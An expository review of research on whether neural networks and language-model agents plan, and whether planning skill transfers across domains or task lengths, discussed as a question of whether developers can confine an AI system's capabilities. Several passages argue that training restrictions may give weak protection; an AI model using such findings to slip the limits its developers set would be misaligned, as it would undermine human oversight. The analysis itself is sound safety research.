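Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe planning for rhymes as universal. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one ending and first lines with the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single point usually made a model switch to the new rhyme about as reliably as it had rhymed before. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second,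 and asked the models to complete the rest. The models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading towards it.

By contrast, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models and found only one that used a stored plan. In many of the larger models, probes could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with activations from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B reliably followed the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its completions. The other models used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme. This experiment used only five pairs of prompts, though the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest was very large.

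Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but a change there would alter the rhyme even in a model that only referred back to that word later. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the model types they tested, including Gemma-3-27B. Their result about the middle of the line is harder to dismiss, but a model that repeatedly used the rhyme sound while generating the line could produce helpful words without ever having selected an ending. Ma and Rui's stricter test is better evidence that a model has formed and stored a plan.

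These experiments cover only the planning a model does silently, over a few words, and not the plans a language-model agent writes out while it reasons, which can be far longer. The models tested are also small by current standards, and silent planning generally improved with size, so the newest models may well do more of it.

### Planning with parts that fit one domain

The Sokoban network plans, since it builds routes, rejects blocked ones and acts on the result. But it does this by marking neighbouring squares on a grid, which wouldn't help with a task like calming an angry customer. We can call this domain-bound planning, a third possibility besides heuristics and general-purpose search. The table shows how the three would differ in a delivery scheduler.

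| | Stored heuristics | Domain-bound planning | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Recalls what worked on similar days | Extends possible routes across an internal road map until one reaches the customer | Gives a road model and a destination to a procedure that accepts any model and goal |
| When a bridge closes | May keep sending vans to it | Finds another route | Finds another route |
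| To plan the loading bay as well | Needs new rules | Needs a model of the bay and a new way to search it | Needs only a model of the bay |

The first two rows are about whether a system plans at all, and the last is about whether its planning can spread to other domains. Testing the scheduler only on roads would not distinguish domain-bound planning from general search, no matter how many bridges were closed.

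Planning would be easier to confine if it were domain-bound. A system with general search could plan about people once it had knowledge of them. A domain-bound planner would also have to develop new search machinery, which would probably take further training.

Finding specialised parts doesn't prove that a planner is domain-bound. A general planner also needs knowledge of each domain, and Leela's rook-shaped attention heads might just encode how rooks move. The evidence from Sokoban is stronger because Taufeeque and colleagues traced the steps of the search itself and found that they were tied to the grid too. The network favours short routes because these usually connect first, not because it has a separate goal that someone could replace. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square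 one.

Leela and the Sokoban networks were each trained on a single game, so general search would have helped them little. They show that a network can plan without a general planner, but not whether a system trained on thousands of kinds of problem would develop one.

### Would one circuit serve two tasks?

Researchers could test for a shared planner in a system that can plan both delivery routes and difficult conversations. They could use patching to find the parts that carry its route plans, disable them, and see whether it can still plan a conversation. They would also need to give it equally hard tasks that require no planning, because damage to something basic, such as its ability to read, would make it worse at everything. If it could no longer plan routes or conversations but did as well as before on the other tasks, it would almost certainly have a shared planner.

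Another test is to change only the system's internal representation of its goal and see whether it makes a competent plan for the new one. The rhyming experiments do this in a small way by replacing one rhyme with another. Bush and colleagues' interventions are less relevant here because they imposed a different route to the same targets. A convincing test of general search would check whether the same search mechanism is used for goals from unrelated domains.

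Maar and colleagues ran a modest version of the shared-circuit test on Gemma2 9B. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering the rhyme. When the model planned the answer to a question, it relied on other parts, and these heads contributed little. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that choosing "a" or "an" used different mechanisms from completing a couplet, although successful planning circuits often had a similar overall shape. They concluded that these models acquire planning abilities piecemeal.

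Both results are only weak evidence against a single planner. The tasks all involved choosing a word slightly in advance, which is simple enough that a model may use a separate trick for each case. A shared planner would be more useful in long and unfamiliar tasks, such as running a research project, but the experiments included none. Bush and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet answered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

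If route planning and conversation planning depended on separate circuits, developers might be able to remove a model's ability to plan conversations while keeping its ability to plan routes. Removing one ability would probably destroy the other if both depended on the same circuit.

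## What counts as transfer, and do models trained on formal planning problems show it?

If a system uses the same machinery to plan routes and conversations, practice at one should make it better at the other. Researchers can test this without examining the network's internals by training a system in some domains and measuring its performance in another. An improvement in the untrained domain is called transfer, but scores can also rise for other reasons.

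### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose a company trains a language model on delivery routes and finds that 60% of the staff rotas it writes are workable. To judge how much the training helped, the company needs to know how the model did beforehand. If 45% of its rotas were already workable, the gain is only 15 points, and better planning may not explain all of it. The model may have learned to format its answers as the marking software expects, or to write longer answers that give it more room to work through the problem.

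A second copy of the model could pick up the same habits from an equal amount of training on a task that needs little planning, such as summarising delivery reports in the same format. If 57% of this copy's rotas were workable, planning skill could explain only three of the 15 points.

Rotas also have to be absent from the training under study. Testing the model on routes in a new city would only show whether it can solve new problems of a kind it has practised. Pretraining complicates this, because a language model has probably read a great many rotas, and the new training might bring out an ability it already had but rarely used. The company could check by giving the original model clear instructions about format, the same length limit as the trained model and several attempts at each rota. If it solved most of them, the training mainly brought out an existing ability. That would hardly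 reassure someone hoping to confine the model, since it could plan rotas before it was trained on routes.

### Near and far transfer in people

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that have little in common with it. Because chess masters are more intelligent than average, some researchers suggested that chess lessons might produce far transfer by improving children's thinking in general.

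*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarises an earlier review that put the average benefit of chess lessons at about a third of a standard deviation. But most of the studies in that review had no active control group (children who spent the same time on a different activity), so the benefit might have come from the excitement of doing something new. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined studies of chess, music and working-memory training, and found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits. They concluded that far transfer is rare.

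A later review, *Cognitive Training*, puts far transfer close to zero for music, video games and working-memory training when trained groups are compared with active control groups. The chess studies with active controls suggest the same, but there are too few to settle the matter. Near transfer has more support. In an n-back task, people say whether the current item matches the one they saw n items earlier. Research cited in *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* found that practice at one such task mainly improves performance on similar tasks. That review also cites an analysis in which the type of control group made no difference, so the importance of active controls is somewhat disputed.

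These findings are a good reason to demand strict controls, but they are weak evidence about whether planning is one general ability. A child who takes up chess can already plan a trip to the shops. If chess lessons don't make the child better at planning such things, the child's general planning ability may have developed earlier, from much broader experience.

### Problems that a computer can check

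Most of the careful experiments on AI use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for the files that domain-independent planners read. One file describes a domain's actions, and a second describes a particular problem, with its objects, starting situation and goal. In PDDL, driving a van takes four lines:

```
(:action drive :parameters (?v ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to))
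  :effect (and (at ?v ?to)
               (not (at ?v ?from))))
```

A van can drive from one place to another if it is at the first and a road leads from there to the second. Afterwards, it is at the second place and no longer at the first.

PDDL is well suited to studying transfer. Software can generate thousands of problems and check every step of a proposed plan, and each domain has an explicit boundary. Researchers can also replace all the names without changing the problem. If "drive" became "xq7" throughout the domain and problem files, a domain-independent planner would still find the same plans.

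### From ten domains to two new ones

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on ten PDDL domains. They generated 40,000 examples, each with a domain description, a problem and a working plan, and set aside a fifth for validation. On 1,000 new problems from the same domains, the model produced a valid plan 82.9% of the time. On 500 problems from two domains it hadn't trained on, Rover and Briefcase, it produced no valid plans.

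Bad luck is unlikely to explain the score of zero. If the model's true success rate had been even 1%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of failing all 500 problems. The paper doesn't report the model's score before training, but a score of zero afterwards means that training didn't improve it.

However, pass-or-fail marking can hide partial progress. The failed plans mostly followed the rules of the new domains, with correct syntax and few impossible actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model could apparently apply unfamiliar rules but not work out which legal moves would lead to the goal.

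Belcamino and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for any valid plan instead of training it to copy a particular one. They started with a version of the model that had seen the examples once, in a shortened format, and that produced valid plans 51.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning quickly raised this to about 80% in the familiar domains, but the score in the two new ones stayed at zero. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the model practiced only in the original ten domains, where it could earn just as much reward through habits specific to those domains as through general skill.

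The experiment used one small model, two unseen domains and one run of each kind of training. It shows that a model can become good at planning in ten domains without becoming a general planner, but larger models or more varied training might give a different result.

### Telling a system the rules

A planner could fail to transfer because its world model does. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the world model separately. They used a large language model to turn descriptions of situations and actions into lists of numbers, then trained a small network to predict the next situation. They counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the network's top five choices out of 128, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance.

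The network succeeded 99.7% of the time on problems it had seen in training and 54.6% on new problems in a familiar domain. When it was trained on one domain and tested on another, it succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an untrained network. Training on eight other domains raised the trained network's rate to 9.2%. The only notable success was 22.3%, after training on Ferry, where a boat carries cars, and testing on Logistics, where trucks and planes carry packages. This was the best of 72 pairings, so it may be partly due to luck, but some near transfer is plausible because both domains involve moving things between places.

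Part of the difficulty was the way the language model represented situations. Listing the same facts in a different order changed one model's numerical representation more than carrying out an action did. Using simple counts of short letter sequences instead raised the success rate on new problems in three familiar domains from 56.8% to 79.4%. Shlomi and colleagues didn't make that comparison across domains, so a better representation might not be enough for far transfer.

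*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) got much better results by including the domain's rules in the network's input. The system turns each problem into a diagram that leaves out names and records each action's role. Picking up a ball in one domain and taking on a lift passenger in another are represented alike, because each makes a later action possible (dropping the ball or letting the passenger out). The diagram also links actions that produce a condition to actions that need it, and marks how many links separate each action from the goal. The network then picks one action at a time, without searching.

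Mangannavar and colleagues trained GADAR on seven domains at a time and tested it on an eighth. It solved 22.6% of the large test problems on average, compared with 3.3% for choosing legal actions at random. A version that identified actions by name solved none. GADAR learned only from solved planning problems, with no general pretraining, so this is the clearest evidence of transfer in these experiments.

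| | Trained in the test domain | Trained only in other domains | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belcamino and colleagues: valid plans | 82.9% | 0% | None given |
| Shlomi and colleagues: next situation in top five | 54.6% (new problems) | 6.6% (one domain), 9.2% (eight) | 4.2% (untrained) |
| Mangannavar and colleagues: problems solved | 58.3% | 22.6% | 3.3% (random legal actions) |

Transfer varied a great deal between domains. GADAR solved 68% of problems in Visitall, where a robot has to visit squares on a grid, but 6% in Gripper and 4% in Logistics. But Logistics is a poor test of transfer, because GADAR solved only 2.7% of Logistics problems even after training on that domain. Loading a truck and loading a plane have the same structure, so a system that ignores names struggles to tell which action it needs.

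Comparing GADAR with random legal actions was essential because those actions succeeded 99.7% of the time on small Visitall problems, which makes GADAR's perfect score there almost uninformative. An untrained network would have been too weak a baseline, since it tends to repeat the same arbitrary choices and can do worse than chance.

GADAR's transfer also depended on help from its designers. Without the links between actions and the extra information about the goal, it solved only 0.6% of problems in unseen domains. The designers had also programmed in the counting of links back from the goal, which is a simple form of backward chaining. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to use general planning information in a new domain, but not that it would discover how to produce this information itself.

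### What happens when the names change?

Meaningful names can make a language model look like a better planner than it is. A model trained on text about vans will predict that "drive" moves one, regardless of the problem's rules. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5-72B 40 problems from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The model solved 27. When the researchers replaced the names of all actions and relationships with meaningless ones, it solved 16, although the shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length. The sample is small, but harder problems can't explain the drop because both tests used the same problems.

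Renaming also hurt the small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained, even though it had practised with renamed problems. Its average score in familiar domains fell from 82.9% to 71.4%. The effect varied widely by domain, with the score falling from 98% to zero in Maintenance and rising from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld. Each problem had its own set of new names, so the model could not rely on their ordinary meanings or learn from one problem what a name meant in the next.

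Superficial changes can matter just as much. When Belcamino and colleagues trained another version on plans without time stamps and brackets, it scored only 4% on Blocksworld. Reinforcement learning on the same format brought the score back to 92%. Someone who saw only the 4% score might have concluded that the model couldn't plan in Blocksworld.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent names that would mislead other models. In a simple task, walking to a particular object, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97% of the time with ordinary names, 94% with random words and 29% with the misleading names. But when they asked it to work out what each name stood for, it was usually right, and it then planned well using its translation. It apparently had trouble interpreting the names and planning at the same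 time.

A drop in performance after renaming therefore shows that a model's planning depends on how the problem is described, not that it can't plan. Good performance after renaming isn't transfer, because changing the names in Blocksworld doesn't change the planning problem.

### How well do the large models plan?

PlanBench, a set of tests that includes Blocksworld and a renamed version of it, has become too easy for the best models. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) introduces 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some involve hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

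| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, beat a competition-winning planner on this set of problems when the problems had ordinary names. It used no tools, but it used far more computing power than the planner.

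People disagree about how Gemini solved the renamed problems. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the losses after renaming confirm that such progress comes from knowledge of the world and not from symbolic search. That seems too strong, since Gemini kept 231 of its 245 solutions. Gemini often recognised a disguised domain, such as Sokoban, from its structure, but this doesn't seem to be what kept its scores up. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and only from 141 to 134 in the four it never did.

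These results show general planning ability within PDDL, but not transfer. Although the problems were new, the domains have been public for years, and Gemini may have trained on many problems like them.

Newer models still perform unevenly on other kinds of puzzle. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of the easy planning tasks and 17.73% of the hard ones, while people solved 99.87% of the easy ones.

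### Where does general planning come from?

The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained solved no Rover problems, while Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems in a similar domain. One explanation is that the small model's training rewarded imitation. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that finds routes through a network of points, choosing each step from its current position and its destination. A model trained to copy examples does best by choosing each step as often as the examples did from the same position and destination. If vans going from the depot to the hospital turned left in seven examples out of ten, the model learns to turn left 70% of the time. Any choice fits the training equally well for a combination of position and destination that never appeared in the examples.

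Reinforcement learning does better in this analysis because the model tries routes that weren't in the examples and learns from those that work. But the model explores only the network it trains on, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning improved planning in the ten familiar domains but not in the two new ones.

The large models differ from the small one in more than size. They learned from far more varied material and can reason at length before answering. Gemini sometimes used more than 65,000 tokens on a single problem, whereas the small model had at most 2,048 to write its plan. Broad training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 had it too and solved only 20 problems. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump to 205 probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. Unless OpenAI discloses what those problems were, outsiders can't tell whether skill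 at mathematics and programming carried over to planning or GPT-5 was trained on planning directly.

Planning may also involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,040 questions about PDDL problems and found that two abilities explained the pattern of answers better than one. The first was judging which actions are possible and what they would change. The second was judging which situations are reachable and which facts must become true on the way to a goal. Larger models that reasoned for longer improved at the first but hardly at the second, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may not share this weakness. But the split closely matches how the small model failed in new domains, where it made legal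 moves that did not lead to the goal.

A simple heuristic can capture some general planning knowledge. Debnath and colleagues tested an old one that estimates a problem's difficulty by ignoring everything that actions undo. Its estimates, which required no training, had a correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan, averaged over three domains. A system trained on three other domains reached 0.40. The comparison somewhat favours the heuristic, which uses the domain's rules, while the trained system received only a summary of each problem. Still, a useful general method exists, and training on a few domains did not produce it.

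This is roughly what we would expect from the compactness argument when a system faces only a few kinds of problem. Ten domains may be too few to make general search worthwhile, as Belcamino and colleagues suggest. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer who wants a confined planner, because a small model trained on a handful of domains seems likely to stay within them. But nobody knows how many domains a model can be trained on before it starts to plan outside them, and a developer who starts from a model like Gemini already has a planner that is general across much of PDDL. To find the threshold, researchers could train copies of one model on ten, 100 and 1,000 domains, with the same total number of examples, and test them all on domains that none had seen.

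## Do language-model agents carry planning skill from one kind of work to another?

A language-model agent starts its training with broad knowledge and some ability to use it. Practice at one kind of work might therefore improve its planning in general, even though practice in ten formal domains did not help a small model in two new ones. Several groups have tested this on games, online shopping, office tasks and software repair. Their agents sometimes improved at work they hadn't practised, but it is much less clear that they improved because they planned better.

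### Two small games

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), a paper on a set of video-game tests for language models, used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. One copy practised Sokoban with a single box on a 6 by 6 board, and the other practised a tiny version of Tetris. The paper then tested both on several tasks they had not practised, including Blocksworld, school mathematics problems, turning questions into database queries, and finding the right product in WebShop, a simulated online store.

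Sokoban practice raised the model's success rate from 9.0% to 17.6% on the simplest version of Tetris and from 7.0% to 19.1% on WebShop. Its mathematics score stayed at about 89%, and its score on database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Tetris practice also helped with Sokoban, Blocksworld and WebShop, though the gains were mostly smaller.

The Blocksworld results suggest that something other than planning improved. The researchers described the blocks in three ways. After Sokoban practice, the model's success rate rose from 9.0% to 29.5% with the blocks drawn as a table and from 17.9% to 32.7% with a list of numbers. With ordinary sentences, the rate hardly changed (64.7% to 64.1%). Better planning should have helped with all three descriptions. The results fit better with practice at reading a Sokoban grid, which would help mainly with compact layouts.

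The WebShop gain also depended on format. During training, the model had to write its reasoning between special tags before giving an answer. Before Sokoban training, it scored 7.0% on WebShop with these tags and 37.9% when it could answer directly. Training raised the score with tags by 12.1 points, which recovered only part of the score lost to the format. When the trained model answered directly, it scored 41.8%, a gain of 3.9 points, or about 10 tasks in a test of 256. Blocksworld described in sentences showed the opposite pattern, with no gain when the model used tags but a rise from 34.0% to 44.9% when it didn't. If Sokoban had improved one general planning ability, the results should not depend so heavily on how the model writes its answers.

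The researchers also trained a copy on school mathematics alone, and it improved little or not at all at Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld. This shows that not just any extra training improves performance on these tasks. But the mathematics copy didn't practise with the tags either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of planning practice from that of familiarity with the format.

### From games to reasoning questions

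In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on two visual games. Snake required it to name the best and worst next moves on a board. Rotation required it to tell from two pictures of an object whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. They then tested it on geometry, mathematics problems with pictures, and questions about scenes of coloured blocks.

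The model averaged 49.1% on these three groups of tests before training and 62.3% after training on Snake. A copy that earned rewards for matching randomly chosen moves averaged 49.4%, so practice with the answer format doesn't explain the gain. The Snake instructions contained mathematical hints, such as to calculate the distance to each apple, but most of the gain remained when Xie and colleagues removed these hints.

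However, Rotation requires no planning, so it serves as a control for planning. Training on it helped just as much as training on Snake, bringing the average to 62.6%. Most of the improvement was on the block scenes, where Snake training raised accuracy from 54.9% to 82.6%. Two models that other groups had trained on reasoning problems did about as well on those scenes, so many kinds of training seem able to bring out this ability.

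*GLYPHBENCH* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to compare training on games with other training. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 games that show each scene as a grid of text characters. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, with the same learning method and settings. The three trained copies and the original model then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems.

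The original model got 56.04% right. The copy trained on games got 63.48%, compared with 62.29% for mathematics and 58.98% for programming. Training on mathematics therefore produced most of the gain seen with games, leaving about 1.2 points that might be specific to games. Chance in the choice of questions probably doesn't explain this difference, but chance in training might, since each copy was trained only once. The ranking also depended on the limit on answer length. The mathematics copy did best when the limit was about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens instead of 32,768.

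Part of the shared gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, 22.55% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. After training on games, 6.54% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced the number of unfinished answers. A model that stops repeating itself will get more questions right, even if it is no better at working out the consequences of an action.

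Outside Reasoning Gym, training on games made no clear difference. The model's score on mathematics competitions went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On two sets of software repair tasks, its score fell from 9.60% to 7.20% on one and rose from 7.99% to 8.85% on the other, and both changes could be due to chance. These repair tasks are more relevant to whether planning can be confined than most of the reasoning questions, because the agent has up to 50 turns and must act on what it learns.

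### Keeping a skill and gaining one

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested transfer between four text-based environments for agents: WebShop, Sokoban, household chores in ALFWorld and laboratory experiments in SciWorld. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on one environment at a time and tested it on the others. Because the model could hardly do anything in SciWorld without example attempts, in the main comparison they first trained the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives its success rates, with each result after training averaged over three training runs.

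| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Trained on ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Trained on WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Trained on Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| Trained on SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The model improved greatly at whatever it practised (in bold), and every other score fell. Another set of experiments left out SciWorld and started the model without the example attempts. Four of the six scores in unpractised environments fell, and the other two rose by less than two points.

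Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe Sokoban as generalising better to SciWorld than ALFWorld does. They mean that the SciWorld score fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after Sokoban practice and to 10.0% after ALFWorld practice. Since the score fell in both cases, Sokoban practice led to better retention of SciWorld skill, but not to transfer.

Liu and colleagues found that retention was best after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld, which simulates laboratory work. In both, tasks were hard to plan and each situation contained a fair amount of information. Household chores look much more like laboratory work than a box-pushing puzzle does, so surface realism was a poor guide to what the model would retain in this comparison. More learning in the practised environment didn't necessarily cause more forgetting. After twice as much Sokoban training, the model had gained 68.4 points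 at Sokoban but still scored 36.9% on WebShop.

The evidence about planning difficulty is rather weak because it rests on a correlation across four environments, and the measure of difficulty, the average number of steps per attempt, was nearly the same for ALFWorld (42.0) and Sokoban (44.0). The evidence about information is stronger because Liu and colleagues directly changed how much information the model received. They added irrelevant details to the descriptions in three of the environments, such as a monitor in the house that showed a shopping page. This improved the model's average score in other environments in all six comparisons. But only one of the 15 individual scores was higher than before training, so the extra details mostly reduced forgetting.

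Written reasoning also made a large difference. The model scored 1.0% on WebShop after training on ALFWorld without step-by-step reasoning, compared with 30.5% after training with it. But in the experiments without example attempts, the model did better on ALFWorld itself without written reasoning (77.0%) than with it (73.0%).

Developers could train an agent to act without reasoning, which might make it excellent at its own job and nearly useless at any other. But this might not confine it for long, because a low score doesn't prove that an ability has gone. The model may have picked up a habit of treating every situation like a kitchen, and a little retraining might undo it.

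### From office work to software

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, found a clearer gain across very different kinds of work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar office work. None of the tasks involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

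The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the share of each task's requirements that it met. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 office tasks kept out of training, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software. The second gain, about 42 of 731 tasks, is unlikely to be just luck in testing, but it comes from a single training run.

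Ritchie and colleagues attribute the trained model's improvement to four behaviours, which they together call "goal-directed execution". They identified these behaviours by comparing the original model's failed attempts with the trained model's successful attempts at the same tasks.

| Behaviour | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal formation: choosing the right immediate target | Calculated a conversion rate upside down, noticed results above 100%, and carried on | Worked out what the columns meant and calculated the rate correctly |
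| State construction: gathering and keeping the relevant facts | Threw away spreadsheet cells that contained formulas | Reopened the file to get the calculated values |
| Goal stability: remembering the main requirements during smaller jobs | Rejected a course as too elementary, then added it while fixing an overloaded semester | Moved another course and kept to the rule |
| Verification: checking that the work has succeeded | Confirmed that new functions were available but left other code calling the old ones | Found the outdated calls, changed them and ran a check |

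Some of these differences also appeared across all 731 software tasks. The trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, compared with 37.5% before training. It reread less of what it had already seen and added about a quarter as many lines of code. Ritchie and colleagues had no good measure of goal stability across all the tasks, so the evidence for it comes only from selected cases.

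The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proved what caused the gain. They looked only at cases where the trained model won, which is likely to make its behaviour look better. They also did not vary the features of the office tasks or compare training on them with an equal amount of software training. Greater persistence, better tool use or closer attention to instructions might explain part of the improvement.

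Kimi may also have learned to check its work partly by writing software, and Qwen may then have picked up a programmer's habits by copying Kimi's office work in the imitation stage. Testing Qwen straight after that stage would help show how much came from Kimi. Giving the original Qwen model a checklist of requirements and telling it to test its changes would help show whether it could already do this when asked.

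Surge AI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because long office tasks are expensive to write and customers have more reason to buy them if training on them also improves programming. That doesn't make the benchmark score wrong, but it's a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment and compare the results with training on software tasks and on simpler office work.

### What training on mathematics adds

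Mathematics is a useful comparison because researchers can teach it to a model in several ways. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversations. It scored 72.4% on school mathematics, compared with 40.7% for the same model trained on conversations alone, but it scored lower on six of eight tests of other kinds of reasoning.

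Long solutions had a very different effect. A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 817 mathematics problems whose solutions included checking and correcting earlier steps. This improved its earlier score by about 10% on a set of hard science questions and 12% on a test of logic. Its answers in other subjects also became longer, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to a "long reasoning mode". The 817 mathematics problems seem more likely to have taught the model to work through a question at length and look for its own mistakes than to have taught it much about science.

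Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved other kinds of reasoning in their comparison. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Huan and others likewise found that reinforcement learning preserved general ability better than supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers. In the Snake experiment, Xie and colleagues found that supervised training lowered the average score from 49.1% to 47.2%, while reinforcement learning with the same game data raised it to 62.3%.

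One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbs less of what a model already knows, because it builds on the model's own successful attempts. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer, since the agents at Meta were also trained that way and mostly got worse at tasks they hadn't practised.

### Is it planning or good working habits?

*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model only for winning in self-play teaches it transferable reasoning. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. One version earned rewards only for winning. Another also received marks from GPT-4 for reasoning in general terms and for building on its earlier conclusions. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the original model scored 50%, the version rewarded only for winning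 45%, and the version also marked on its reasoning 60%.

The games were the same for both versions, so practice at winning them can't explain the difference. GPT-4 favoured methods that are also useful in mathematics, such as listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each. Its guidance therefore taught general reasoning, and the improvement is better evidence of the effect of what Feng and colleagues rewarded than of the effect of playing games alone.

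Most of the gains in these studies look more like better working habits than better planning. The models finished their answers, checked their results, kept track of requirements or got used to a format. Better planning would mean predicting consequences more accurately or finding good plans that the model would previously have missed.

Tasks where mistakes are hard to undo, such as Sokoban, should help to distinguish forethought from checking afterwards, because checking comes too late. When the agents at Meta reasoned step by step, practice in other environments never raised their Sokoban score by more than 1.5 points and usually lowered it. Without written reasoning, practice at WebShop raised the score from 12.5% to 17.8% in one set of experiments, but none of the other four scores rose. In *lmgame-Bench*, practice at Tetris raised the Sokoban score only from 11.3% to 13.3%. These results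 show little sign that forethought transferred, though the models were small and Sokoban may be unusually hard for them.

This offers only limited reassurance about confinement. Suppose a company trains a language-model agent on deliveries until it reliably checks the result of each action and keeps track of its goal, and someone then asks it to persuade a reluctant supplier to lower a price. The agent has already learned a good deal about persuasion from pretraining. After the delivery training, it would also detect that its first email had failed, keep track of the supplier's objections, and try a different approach. It would probably be better at persuasion than before, although nobody had trained it to persuade and its ability to predict people had not improved.

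Good working habits can make an agent more effective only where it already has some relevant knowledge. The same training would not make a scheduler more persuasive if its world model contained only roads and vans. If habits are most of what transfers, restricting an agent's practice to one kind of work gives weak protection when the agent knows about many others. To find out what the training changed, developers would have to test the agent on the work they hope it can't do, as well as on the work they trained it for.

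## Does skill learned on short tasks extend to long ones?

A company could restrict how long an agent's practice tasks last, rather than what kind of work they involve. It might train a delivery agent only on jobs that take a person a few hours, such as planning one afternoon's routes, and hope that the agent could not manage a month-long project.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined a similar case, a system trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the data, but after running for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing. He thought long-term memory might be a specific skill that a system would lack unless trained in it, even if the system could reason powerfully and generally over short periods.

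Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention was an obvious way to reduce the danger, but he doubted the limits would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, an early language model, was trained with an attention window (the earlier text a model can use) of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. This tenfold extension didn't surprise Ngo, who assumed that a hundredfold one would eventually happen too. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if Transformer-XL's extension had been a hundredfold.

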